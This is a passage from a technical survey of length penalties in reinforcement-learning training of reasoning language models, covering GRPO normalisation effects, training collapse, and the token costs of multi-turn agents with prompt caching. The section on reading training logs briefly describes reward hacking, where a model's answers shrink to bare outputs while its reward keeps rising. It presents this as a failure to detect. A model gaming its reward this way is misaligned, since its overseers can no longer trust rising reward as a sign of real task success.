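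| 0.4 | 82.3% | 105 | 83.3% | 1,719 | 51.3% | 9,832 |

At α = 0.2, responses on MATH-500 were about half as long as before training, and accuracy was five points lower. Training with no penalty also shortened responses, so the α = 0 run is a fairer baseline. Compared with that run, the penalty reduced token use by 41% and accuracy by 4.4 points. It reduced token use by 81% on GSM8K but by only 21% on AIME.

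The exchange rate makes such a sweep easier to read. On MATH-500, raising α from 0 to 0.1 loses about 1.2 points of accuracy per thousand tokens saved. The next step, to 0.2, loses 4.5 points per thousand, and the step to 0.4 loses 19. A designer willing to give up at most 0.02 of accuracy, or two points, per thousand tokens should stop at 0.1. This calculation isn't reliable for the AIME columns, because the benchmark has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points may be noise, and token use doesn't fall steadily as α rises.

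GRPO can cancel the penalty weight α because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their length terms, which scale with α, so the division removes it. For example, two correct responses with rewards of 0.946 and 0.854 at α = 0.2 would earn 0.995 and 0.985 at α = 0.02, but GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases. Under GRPO's formula, α therefore changes the strength of the penalty only in groups that contain both successes and failures. Arora and Zanette left out the division for this reason, after finding that dividing made length and accuracy fall sharply.

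Later sweeps suggest that using fewer tokens doesn't always reduce accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares three small models trained under several penalties and strengths, with the rest of the set-up matched. Accuracy often peaked at a middle length. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens with its best penalty, compared with 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens without one. The pattern held with twice the token limit at test time, so truncated answers don't explain it.

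Nohara and colleagues traced the peak to two opposing effects. As average length grew, the model's most frequent answer was right on more problems, but individual attempts strayed from that answer more often. The best length therefore depends on how the model is used. A service that takes a majority vote over many answers can gain from longer reasoning than one that samples a single answer. On AIME 2025, the hardest test, accuracy kept rising with length for two of the three models. The best strength also varied between models and penalties, so copying a weight from another paper is risky. A method may not shorten responses at all. When Nohara and colleagues tried GFPO's rule of keeping the 8 shortest of 16 responses, responses got longer.

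### Why one weight fits tasks badly

Hard tasks need more tokens, so a penalty strong enough to remove waste on easy tasks can make hard ones not worth attempting. Suppose half the tasks are easy and both policies always solve them, while A solves 20% of the hard ones and B solves 60%. Overall success is still 60% for A and 80% for B. B's extra 15,000 tokens make no difference to success on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they raise it by 40 points, which increases the reward if the penalty is below about 0.027 per thousand tokens. At a penalty of 0.02, A earns an average reward of 0.50 and B earns 0.40, but a model that used A's length on easy tasks and B's on hard ones would earn 0.55.

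In principle, then, using the same penalty strength for every task already rewards a model for adapting its token use to the task, if every solved task is worth the same. During training, however, a model that can't yet tell easy tasks from hard ones may learn to be brief on all of them. Its current success rate on hard tasks may also understate what it could achieve after more training, so the penalty can stop it from making attempts it would have learned from.

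Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, reduce the price on hard problems. Their adaptive length penalty estimates difficulty from p, the share of the K attempts at a problem that succeed:

R = s − λ × n × max(p, 1/K)

With 16 attempts per problem, the full penalty applies to a problem that the model always solves, a quarter of it to one that the model solves four times, and a sixteenth to one that it never solves. Estimating the success rate needs no extra computation, because GRPO already samples a group of attempts. Unlike Arora and Zanette's reward, this one also applies the penalty to wrong answers.

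After 100 training steps, DeepScaleR-1.5B used 646 tokens per problem on MATH-500, down from 2,326, and accuracy went from 81% to 80%. On AIME it used 2,254, down from 3,906, and accuracy went from 22% to 24%. All of these tests cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, close to the original model's average on AIME, so the original might have done better with a higher limit. Across three benchmarks, the trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, compared with 2.41 times for the original. A model that Arora and Zanette had trained with α = 0.2 reached a ratio of 4.57 without scaling by difficulty, though it started from a different model.

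The scaling by solve rate may explain less of this result than it seems to. The penalty was 10⁻⁷ per token, so 10,000 extra tokens lowered the reward by at most 0.001, which is negligible next to the difference of 1 between a right and a wrong answer. But in groups where every attempt succeeded, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would have turned these tiny differences into advantages as large as those between right and wrong answers. That alone puts most of the pressure to shorten responses on easy problems. When every attempt fails, the division also cancels the factor 1/K, and the shortest failure gets a large positive advantage unless the training code discards such groups. Results on another small model are consistent with this explanation. When Xiang and colleagues made the penalty ten times smaller, responses on MATH-500 still fell from 2,804 to 1,063 tokens, compared with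 679 at the original penalty, although a 4,096-token limit during training may also have shortened them.

### Penalising only surplus length

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, keep a single weight but restrict when it applies. Their method, Short-RL, has three rules:

- It charges only correct answers, and measures their length against the shortest and longest correct answers in the group.
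- It leaves a neutral zone. Correct answers within a set distance of the shortest one, 200 tokens in the logic experiment, all get the same length reward of 0.5.
- It switches the length reward off when the accuracy of the current batch is more than a set margin, such as five percentage points, below the best batch so far.

A correct answer of length n beyond the neutral zone gets a length reward of 0.5 − (n − shortest) / (longest − shortest). If correct answers range from 500 to 1,500 tokens, one of 650 tokens is inside the neutral zone and gets 0.5, one of 1,000 gets 0 and one of 1,500 gets −0.5. The neutral zone removes the incentive to cut a few tokens from an answer that is already short. But the length reward drops abruptly at the edge of the zone, in this example from 0.5 at 700 tokens to about 0.3 at 701.

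Yuan and colleagues tested Short-RL on logic puzzles and on three existing recipes for training maths models. On the puzzles, it reached 93% accuracy with a final length of 535 tokens, compared with 79% and 2,632 tokens for success-only training. The gains on maths were smaller. Accuracy stayed within two points of success-only training in all three recipes, and final responses were 20% to 45% shorter. In the same recipes, Arora and Zanette's reward lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points at weights between 0.02 and 0.10.

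When Yuan and colleagues added the rules one at a time on the puzzles, penalizing only correct answers was enough to prevent the worst shortening, and all three rules together gave the highest accuracy. With no neutral zone, responses were shortest but accuracy fell, whereas zones of 100, 200 and 300 tokens all worked about equally well. Keeping the penalty on regardless of accuracy also gave shorter but less accurate responses. Because the accuracy switch relies on the best batch accuracy so far, which can only rise, a batch of unusually easy problems could keep the penalty off for a long time.

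### A bound that protects correct answers

Under Short-RL's rules, a long correct answer can still receive a negative advantage. If the penalty takes the answer's reward below the group's average, training makes that answer less likely, as it does with a wrong one. *SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the largest penalty weight that avoids this.

Let eᵢ be the number of tokens by which correct answer i exceeds a target length, with eᵢ = 0 for wrong answers and for correct answers within the target. The reward is sᵢ − w × eᵢ, where w is the weight. If q is the share of wrong answers in the group, the average reward is (1 − q) − w × mean(e). The correct answer with the largest excess has the most to lose, so the condition is

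1 − w × max(e) ≥ (1 − q) − w × mean(e)

Rearranging gives the bound:

w ≤ q / (max(e) − mean(e))

SmartThinker uses the largest weight allowed, recalculated for every group. In the date-bug group, the successes took 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and half the attempts failed. With a target of 2,000 tokens, the excesses are 0, 6,000, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1,500, so the bound is 0.5 / (6,000 − 1,500), or 0.111 per thousand tokens. The short success gets a reward of 1, the long one 0.333 and the failures 0. The long success's reward equals the group average, so its advantage is zero and training neither encourages nor discourages it. A weight of 0.111 is far higher than any of the money-based weights above. The bound keeps training from discouraging correct answers, but it doesn't measure what tokens are worth to the user.

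If every answer is correct, q is zero and so is the weight. SmartThinker therefore applies no pressure on problems the model always solves, which is where Xiang and colleagues apply the most. Responses to easy problems still get shorter, presumably because what the model learns from groups with both correct and incorrect answers carries over. The smallest model tested went from 5,420 to 2,645 tokens per response on MATH-500.

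The target length is an estimate of the length at which an answer is most likely to be right. It is based on the assumption that the lengths of all answers follow one bell curve and the lengths of correct answers follow another. If all answers average 5,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and correct answers average 4,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000, the target is about 3,700. Hu and colleagues call the assumption highly idealised, and a group of eight answers gives only a rough estimate of either curve.

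Replacing the adjustable weight with a fixed one lowered average accuracy from 61.9% to 57.5%. It also shortened responses from 5,169 to 3,644 tokens, so the fixed weight may simply have been too strong. A fairer test would have compared the two weights at equal response length.

The table compares these methods. "Before" means the starting model, except in the Short-RL row, where it means a model after success-only training.

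| Method | What adjusts the pressure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALU, 1.5B model | Whether a question's success rate reaches 80% | 48.6% | 56.2% | 10,280 | 3,537 |
| Short-RL, DeepScaleR recipe | Batch accuracy | 47.2% | 48.0% | 3,072 | 1,700 |
| SmartThinker, 1.5B model | Share of wrong answers in the group | 60.7% | 61.9% | 9,980 | 5,169 |
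| SmartThinker, 7B model | Share of wrong answers in the group | 73.1% | 74.5% | 8,463 | 5,382 |

The methods were tested on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank them. All of them cut token use by roughly half without losing accuracy, whereas Arora and Zanette lost some accuracy at a similar saving. But only the Short-RL row separates the effect of the length reward from the ordinary benefits of reinforcement learning. Much of PALU's 7.6-point gain probably comes from those benefits, because its starting model had not been trained with reinforcement learning before.

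### When to start charging

Early in training, a model may need long attempts to discover how to solve a task, and a length penalty can suppress them. According to Yuan and colleagues, the developers of Moonshot AI's reasoning model Kimi k1.5 first trained it on the ordinary reward and added the length reward later, noting that penalizing length early could harm training. Yuan and colleagues followed the same order on the logic puzzles. Compared with success-only training, adding the penalty late cut the final length from 2,632 to 763 tokens and raised accuracy from 79% to 82%.

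Starting the penalty late saves no tokens during the first stage, when the model produces its longest responses. Responses in the reproduction averaged 1,477 tokens over that stage, compared with 889 over all of Short-RL's training. Short-RL's accuracy switch doesn't strictly impose a late start, since the first batch is by definition the best so far. In practice, the penalty was often off in the early steps because accuracy was unstable. *AALC* (2025) ties the start more directly to competence by phasing in the length reward as accuracy on a separate validation set approaches a target. A setting controls how long to wait.

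For hard caps, there is a theory of how little room is too little. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, define the relative budget as

ξ = H / E[T]

The relative budget is H/E[T], where H is the token cap and E[T] is the average number of tokens the current model needs to reach its first correct solution. If a problem takes 10,000 tokens on average, a cap of 5,000 gives a relative budget of 0.5 and a cap of 20,000 gives 2.

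The theory has three cases. When ξ is far below 1, successes are so rare that nearly every group contains only failures, and the number of attempts needed to learn anything grows without limit. When ξ is around 1 or slightly higher, groups contain both successes and failures, and the model learns the most from each attempt. When ξ is very large, learning is stable but slow, because the model already solves most problems well within the cap.

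Measurements on three small models fit this account. The learning signal was almost absent below a relative budget of about 0.8 and strongest at around 1.5 to 2. Wachi and colleagues also trained two models with GRPO under different caps. Accuracy was negligible at very small relative budgets, rose steeply at budgets near 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5. The theory is limited because it assumes a higher reward for earlier solutions, instead of the usual 1 or 0, and leaves out problems that the model can't solve at all.

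This suggests starting with a cap of 1.5 to 2 times the tokens that the model currently needs, and lowering it only as the model comes to need fewer. For example, a model that needs 10,000 tokens would start with a cap of 15,000 to 20,000, which could fall to 10,000 once the model needs only 5,000. The need for this room may explain why Hou and colleagues' staged caps worked better on small models than going straight to 2,000 tokens. The designer should measure E[T] with a generous limit, because under a tight one only the short solutions finish, so the estimate is too low and the cap looks roomier than it is.

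## How length penalties make training collapse

Some training runs with a length penalty go well for several hundred steps and then fail. Answers become too short to solve the tasks, accuracy falls, and neither length nor accuracy recovers. Researchers call this collapse. It can happen even when the penalty weight looks far too small to matter, most likely because of a step in GRPO's calculations.

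### Eleven rewards on one small model

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters, under 11 different rewards. They kept everything else the same: about 15,000 maths problems, groups of 16 attempts and 1,200 training steps. Several of the rewards follow one formula:

R = s + α × s × f(n) − β × (1 − s) × f(n)

Here f(n) = 1 − n/L, where L is the 8,192-token maximum. The weight α sets the bonus for short correct answers, and β sets the penalty for wrong ones. Lee and colleagues held α at 0.3 and varied β. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens. The table gives accuracy and average tokens during training.

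| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

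The run with β = 0.01 lost 23 points of accuracy, even though that β is only one thirtieth of α. Overall, Lee and colleagues count 8 collapses out of 8 for rewards that apply a continuous length penalty to wrong answers, and 1 out of 6 for the rest. Those counts add up to 14 outcomes from 11 configurations, and the repeated run at β = 0 explains only one of the extra three. They conclude that penalizing the length of wrong answers is the main cause of collapse, and that removing this penalty is necessary but not sufficient to prevent it.

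Even in the run described as stable, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems harder than those in MATH-500, fell from 55.3% to 33.2%. The MATH-500 results hardly show this damage.

### How normalisation cancels the weight

Suppose every attempt in a group fails and the reward subtracts β for each token. The rewards are then −βnᵢ, with a mean of −β × mean(n) and a standard deviation of β × std(n). Putting these into GRPO's formula for the advantage gives

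Aᵢ = (−βnᵢ + β × mean(n)) / (β × std(n)) = (mean(n) − nᵢ) / std(n)

When every attempt in a group fails, the weight β cancels out of the advantages. If four attempts at the date bug fail after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.0001 per thousand tokens. In a group with two passes and two failures, a pass has an advantage of only about +1, so training reinforces the shortest failure in the first group more strongly than a working fix in the second.

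In a group with both right and wrong answers, the weight of the length penalty still matters, because the gap between right and wrong answers accounts for most of the standard deviation. At a success rate of 70%, the standard deviation is about 0.46. If the penalty β is 0.01 for an answer of maximum length, 7,000 extra tokens on a wrong answer change its advantage by about 0.02, while right and wrong answers differ by about 2.2. Lee and colleagues argue that this slight pressure accumulates over thousands of updates. It may, but it is only about 1% of the signal for correctness, so groups whose answers are all right or all wrong are a more plausible cause of collapse.

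When every attempt in a group is wrong, the advantage under Lee and colleagues' formula stays bounded, however close the attempts are in length. Lee and colleagues claim instead that it grows without limit as the lengths converge, because the standard deviation approaches zero, and that this produces explosive updates. With two attempts, the advantage is half the difference in length divided by the standard deviation, which is also half the difference, so the result is exactly 1. For a group of G attempts, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is about 3.9 for 16 attempts. Training code also usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation, so the advantage shrinks towards zero when rewards are nearly identical.

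The push towards short failures doesn't depend on β, so a designer can't soften it by choosing a smaller weight. How often it occurs depends on the mix of problems. Lee and colleagues calculate that a problem the model solves 20% of the time produces an all-wrong group of 16 in 2.8% of cases, while a problem it never solves produces one every time.

### The same cancellation among correct answers

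The weight also cancels when every attempt in a group succeeds, as noted earlier for Arora and Zanette's α. *LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives both cases. If all four attempts at the date bug had succeeded, the one with 8,000 tokens would have an advantage of −1.34. Training would discourage that working fix more strongly than it discourages a failure in a group with equal numbers of successes and failures. Correct answers can still be discouraged when the group includes a failure. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives the case of 15 correct answers out of 16, where a longer-than-average correct answer can have a negative advantage.

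All-correct groups become more common as a model improves. If the model solves a problem 99% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts will be all correct. A growing share of updates then rewards brevity at full strength and carries no information about correctness. This could explain why one of the two correct-only runs collapsed, and the explanation doesn't depend on exploding advantages.

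It doesn't explain why the other run's performance on MATH-500 didn't collapse. One possible reason is that shortening limits itself. Once answers become short enough to cause mistakes, groups contain failures again, and longer successes earn positive advantages. This works only if the model still produces some long attempts, because if all 16 attempts in a group happen to be short, there is no long success to reinforce.

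### Which charge did the damage

Lee and colleagues' formulas cast doubt on their explanation of the collapse. The wrong-answer term is −β × (1 − n/L), which penalises a wrong answer of a few tokens by almost β and one of the maximum length by nothing. As printed, the term favours longer wrong answers, but their explanation and proof assume the opposite.

This may be a misprint, but the results fit the printed version rather well. Runs with larger β had longer answers at steps 400 and 600 and collapsed later. By step 800, answers averaged 1,005 tokens in the run with β at 0.01, close to the 970 tokens in the collapsed run with no penalty on wrong answers. That suggests the bonus for short correct answers drove the collapse in both runs. With one run at each positive β, chance could also have produced this order.

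Two published methods in the comparison also raise doubt about whether penalizing long wrong answers causes the collapse. GRPO-LEAD, as printed, gives every wrong answer a flat −1 regardless of length, yet it still fell to 55.8%. ReCut subtracts 1/n from a wrong answer, which favours longer ones, and it fell to 65.6%. A plain linear penalty, R = s − 0.3n/L, is the clearest case of penalizing long wrong answers, and it ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens.

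All of these rewards are also higher for shorter correct answers, so the count of 8 out of 8 is weak evidence about the role of wrong answers. Penalizing length only in correct answers is still the safer choice. When every answer in a group is wrong, they all get the same reward, so the group doesn't push the model towards short failures. In Yuan and colleagues' puzzle experiments, this rule alone prevented the worst shortening.

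### ACOER's three remedies

Lee and colleagues propose a reward called ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward). A wrong answer has no length term, and a correct one earns

R = 1 + α × g(n/B), where g(x) = log(1 + 5(1 − x)) / log 6

It has three parts:

1. β is zero, so the length of a wrong answer never affects its reward.
2. The budget B replaces the fixed maximum. It is 85% of a running average of correct answers' lengths, and never less than 512 tokens. If correct answers average 4,000 tokens, B is 3,400, and g is 0.70 for an answer of 1,700 tokens and 0 for one of 3,400. As answers shorten, B shrinks with them, which keeps the bonus from growing simply because the model has become briefer.
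3. The weight α starts at 0.02 and adapts to accuracy after 200 steps. It rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% at a time if accuracy has dropped by two points or more over a 100-step window. It stays between 0.01 and 0.5.

The formula needs a floor because its logarithm is undefined once n/B reaches 1.2. With B at 85% of the average, that happens for any correct answer at least 2% longer than average.

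After 1,200 steps, ACOER scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before. Training on accuracy alone also shortened answers, to 4,091 tokens at 88.8%, so 48% is a fairer estimate of the reward's own effect. Accuracy on OlympiadBench stayed at 55.3% while tokens fell by 46%.

ACOER cut the largest share of tokens on easy problems. On the easiest of MATH-500's five levels, it cut tokens by 79% with no loss of accuracy. On the hardest level, it cut them by 53%, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. That level has only 134 problems, so the drop amounts to five problems. On MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult problems, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.1%. The drop on MATH-500's hardest level may therefore be noise, though a brevity bonus should do the most harm on the hardest problems.

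There is less evidence that ACOER prevents collapse, because Lee and colleagues report only one run of it. One of their two runs with a fixed correct-only reward also lasted 1,200 steps on MATH-500 without collapsing, so ACOER's success could be luck. ACOER's control loop also works only through mixed groups, because under GRPO's formula, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.01 leaves the advantages in all-correct groups unchanged.

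### Repairing the optimisation instead

A different diagnosis comes from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, who argue that poor optimisation costs accuracy, and that crude penalties are not to blame. They used about the crudest penalty there is, a cap of 4,000 tokens with zero reward for anything longer, and trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1. They identify three problems and a fix for each:

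- The cap makes rewards noisier, because it cuts off many good answers early in training. Under GRPO, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME kept falling. When they divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps.
- The model's choice of words narrows too quickly. GRPO's clipping blocks updates to about 1% of tokens, and many of these are words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that open a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper clipping limit lets the model keep learning from them.
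- Many groups teach nothing. At the start, all 16 attempts scored zero on nearly half the problems, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 succeeded on almost 40%. Discarding both kinds and drawing new problems keeps the batch full of mixed groups.

With all three fixes, the 7B model's output fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens across five maths benchmarks, while its AIME accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 55.4% before training. When Liu and colleagues combined the recipe with more elaborate penalties, the resulting models stayed on the same frontier between accuracy and length. On Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a stronger starting model, the recipe cut tokens by about 55%, but AIME accuracy dropped from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues blame the public training problems, which may be too easy for such a model.

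A cap gives only rewards of 0 or 1, so a group with a single outcome has no length term for normalisation to inflate. Two of the fixes matter more when the penalty is graded. Normalising across the whole batch preserves the penalty's weight, and discarding groups with a single outcome removes the groups in which that weight cancels. The filter must identify these groups from the verifier's results, because a graded penalty gives the answers in an all-correct group different rewards, and a filter for identical rewards would keep that group.

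The next table shows the advantage of the shortest of four correct answers (2,000 to 8,000 tokens, as before) at two values of α, assuming a batch standard deviation of 0.45.

| Normalisation | α = 0.3 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Subtract the group mean and don't divide | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| Subtract the group mean, divide by the batch's standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.008 |
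| Standardise success and length separately, then apply the weight (GDPO) | 0.40 | 0.013 |

The last row is the method from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), shown without its final rescaling over the batch. The paper's length reward was 1 for any answer within 4,000 tokens, right or wrong. Under GRPO, the 1.5B model's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps while its longest answers grew longer, whereas under GDPO correctness kept improving. The GRPO result shows that threshold penalties like this one can destabilise training. Lee and colleagues argue that such penalties are immune to collapse, and the failure here did take a different form, since answers didn't become too short.

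The same experiments provide evidence of the cancellation. On the 7B model trained with GRPO, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by less than half a percentage point. Leaving out the division does not always solve the problem. It worked for Arora and Zanette, but when Liu and colleagues tried it on a tool-calling task with separate rewards for correct calls and correct format, the model never learned the format.

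### The dilution argument

*Think Dense, Not Long* traces the damage to mixed groups instead. Suppose k of G answers are correct, with an average length of L̄, and the reward is s × (1 − γn). Subtracting the group's mean reward from that of a correct answer gives

(1 − k/G) − γ × (n − (k/G) × L̄)

This comparison sets n, the length of a correct answer, against a fraction of L̄, the average length of correct answers, because wrong answers count as zeros in the mean. A fair comparison would use L̄ itself. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and average 8,000 tokens, the comparison length is 2,000, so a correct answer of average length is treated as 6,000 tokens too long. The paper calls this the dilution of the length baseline and argues that it over-penalises correct answers to hard problems.

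The algebra is right, but the effect is mild. With γ at 0.02 per thousand tokens, dilution lowers the advantage of an average correct answer from 0.75 to 0.63. It lowers the advantage of every correct answer in the group by the same 0.12, so it doesn't change which lengths training favors. The derivation also leaves out the division by the standard deviation. If the correct answers are equally long, that division restores their advantage to its value without the penalty.

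The paper's ablation doesn't support the over-penalising explanation either. The full method compares lengths only among correct answers and scales the penalty by the share of correct answers in the group. If over-penalising were the problem, including wrong answers in the comparison should have made answers too short. Instead, answers on MATH-500 were longer, at 3,973 tokens compared with 3,248 for the full method.

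Another result in the paper fits the cancellation among correct answers better than it fits dilution. Training DeepScaleR-1.5B using GRPO with a linear penalty reduced accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K from 86.9% to 77.2%, and average length from 1,700 tokens to 224. Accuracy on the harder AIME 2025 problems fell less, from 31.1% to 27.5%. Dilution is strongest where few attempts succeed, so it should do more damage on hard problems, whereas the cancellation is strongest where every attempt succeeds. However, the training problems all came from competitions, so the loss on GSM8K is a side effect of what the model learned on harder material.

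### Recognising collapse in the logs

When training collapses, the reward falls, whereas a model that games its reward keeps raising it. In Lee and colleagues' run with the linear penalty, the average reward implied by the MATH-500 results was about 0.68 before training, 0.75 at step 400 and 0.66 at step 1,200, after the model had collapsed. GRPO had stopped increasing the reward as designed, because normalisation changes how much each part of the reward counts.

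*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction under different names. In length collapse, which the paper treats as reward hacking, token counts drop sharply while the reward keeps rising. This happened with Qwen2.5-7B under a cosine-shaped length reward, and the model answered a simple inequality without showing any working. In training collapse, token counts and reward fall together, as they did when the same model was trained with Xiang and colleagues' adaptive penalty.

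| Average length | Training reward | Held-out accuracy | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, then levels off | Rises | Steady | Useful shortening |
| Falls sharply | Rises | Falls | Gaming |
| Falls sharply | Falls | Falls | Collapse |
| Falls, then rises again | Stalls or falls | Falls | Wrong answers are rambling |

A drop in response length is often the earliest sign of collapse. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a model on a single example that rewarded bare final answers. Average length fell from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps, mostly in the first 20, and benchmark accuracy dropped only afterwards. But *Step-GRPO* (2026) reports a run with a fixed length penalty in which accuracy fell from about 0.82 to 0.74 at the same time as length, so the warning may come too late.

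Another signal is the share of groups in which every reward is identical. Lee and colleagues found that this share stayed below 0.35 in stable runs, while in collapsing runs it passed 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy fell. When all answers receive a penalty that increases with length, identical rewards require identical lengths, so a high share would mean the model is giving nearly the same short answer each time.

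Frequent checkpoints limit the damage from a collapse. At step 400, ReCut scored 87.6% on MATH-500 using 2,487 tokens, not far from ACOER's final result, and the linear penalty scored 86.8% using 3,279. Lee and colleagues picked these checkpoints knowing how the runs continued, but a designer who tracks accuracy on a validation set could stop at a similar point.

### How far the results carry

Most of the detailed evidence comes from one 1.7-billion-parameter model answering maths problems. Lee and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights (LoRA) and tested most rewards in only one run, because each run took about 48 GPU-hours. Larger models may be less prone to collapse. *To Think or Not to Think* trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO on s − n/n_max, which penalizes every answer for its length. The 1.7B model's answers shortened abruptly after about 35 steps and its accuracy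 dropped. The 4B model's answers shortened and then grew again, because its wrong answers became long and often incoherent while its correct ones kept shrinking. The 8B model stayed fairly stable, with only a slight rebound in length. Penalizing wrong answers for their length therefore doesn't always cause collapse, at least within a run of that length.

Larger models can collapse too. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the cosine-shaped reward, and its answers ended up averaging 9 tokens. Its accuracy over five benchmarks was 9.5%, compared with 15.9% after success-only training. The model was already weak at these problems before training, so most of its groups probably contained few or no successes. An agent learning hard software tasks can start in the same position. A designer can check for this before adding any penalty by counting how many groups are all right or all wrong.

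## Charging agents that work over many turns

An agent makes dozens of requests during one attempt, each carrying the whole history, whereas a model answering a maths problem gives one response. The usual counts can rank the same two agent attempts differently, so a designer has to decide what to count before choosing a formula.

### How resent history adds up

Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, some from the agent and some from its tools. The first request sends 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the twentieth 40,000, so the total input over 20 turns is

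2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens

Only 40,000 of those tokens are new. A 40-turn attempt would send 1.64 million tokens in total, almost four times as many. In *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me*, Diogo (2026) also describes the cost of a session as growing with the square of its length.

The timing of a tool call therefore matters as well as its size. Opening a 2,000-token file in the first of 20 turns adds 40,000 tokens to the total, but opening it in the last adds only 2,000. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cost that compounds.

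In Li and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Verified, the small model Qwen3.5-4B averaged 68.7 turns and 4.5 million tokens per task before further training. Input made up 99.6% of those tokens, so a penalty on only the text the model writes would apply to about 18,000 of them. Such a penalty could still lower the total, because an agent that writes less may also take fewer turns.

### What rereading costs

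Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. As the model reads each token, it calculates intermediate states that it needs for later tokens. With prompt caching, the provider stores those states and reuses them if the next request begins with the same text. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), a newsletter from a company that routes requests to many providers, works out the cost of a million typical agent tokens at the prices of Claude Sonnet 5:

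| Type of token | Price per million | Share of tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.20 | 87% | $0.17 |
| New input | $2.00 | 12% | $0.24 |
| Output | $10.00 | 1% | $0.10 |
| All | | 100% | $0.51 |

The same million tokens would cost $2.08 without caching. A plain token count weights a cached token and an output token equally, although the output token costs 50 times as much.

These figures leave out the surcharge that some providers add for writing to the cache. OpenAI's documentation lists cache writes at 1.25 times the ordinary input price for its recent models. The surcharge can matter more than the discount. *Your prompt is 3% of the tokens* (Ward, 2026) breaks down one planning run by a software agent that used 9.9 million tokens. Cache writes were only 12% of the tokens but accounted for 61% of the bill, and new input and output together for 3%. Ward priced output the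 same as input, though. If output cost five times as much as input, as on Sonnet 5, new input and output would make up between 7% and 8% of the bill.

Caching only works for the opening part of a request that exactly matches an earlier one. If an early token changes, the provider has to process everything after it again. OpenAI therefore advises developers to append new messages instead of rewriting earlier ones, and warns that summarising or truncating the history can reset the cache.

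An agent can therefore use fewer tokens and still cost more. In the 20-turn example, 40,000 new tokens cost $0.08 and 380,000 cached ones cost $0.076, for a total of about $0.16 (counting input only and ignoring the charge for cache writes). Suppose the agent's software now shortens old tool results before every request and removes 60% of the input. If the edits leave nothing that matches the cache, the remaining 168,000 tokens all cost the full price, and the total rises to $0.34. On models where cached input costs a twentieth as much as new input, the shortened version would cost nearly three times as much as the full one.

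Li and colleagues found the same effect when they applied four ways of saving tokens to the untrained Qwen3.5-4B. They estimated cost afterwards by weighting new input at 1, cached input at 0.1 and output at 4.

| Change to the agent | Tasks solved | Tokens (millions) | Input read from cache | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 4.5 | 92.4% | 1.0 |
| Pruning irrelevant code (SWE-Pruner) | 33.0% | 4.3 | 86.3% | 1.4 |
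| Pruning and summarising the history | 31.4% | 3.2 | 71.9% | 1.3 |
| Hiding old tool results | 30.0% | 3.8 | 80.3% | 1.3 |
| Limiting the number of turns | 29.0% | 3.0 | 89.2% | 0.7 |

All three methods that edit the history used fewer tokens but cost more money. Only the turn limit saved money, and it reduced the number of solved tasks the most.

### Tokens, calls, money or time

The next table uses the prices above to compare three hypothetical attempts at the date bug, each adding 40,000 tokens to the history. The third is the shortened version from the earlier example.

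| Attempt | Tool calls | Input tokens | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 turns, 2,000 new tokens each | 20 | 420,000 | $0.16 |
| 10 turns, 4,000 new tokens each | 10 | 220,000 | $0.12 |
| 20 turns, with old results shortened | 20 | 168,000 | $0.34 |

A reward based on tokens favours the third attempt, which is the most expensive. A reward based on calls or money favours the second.

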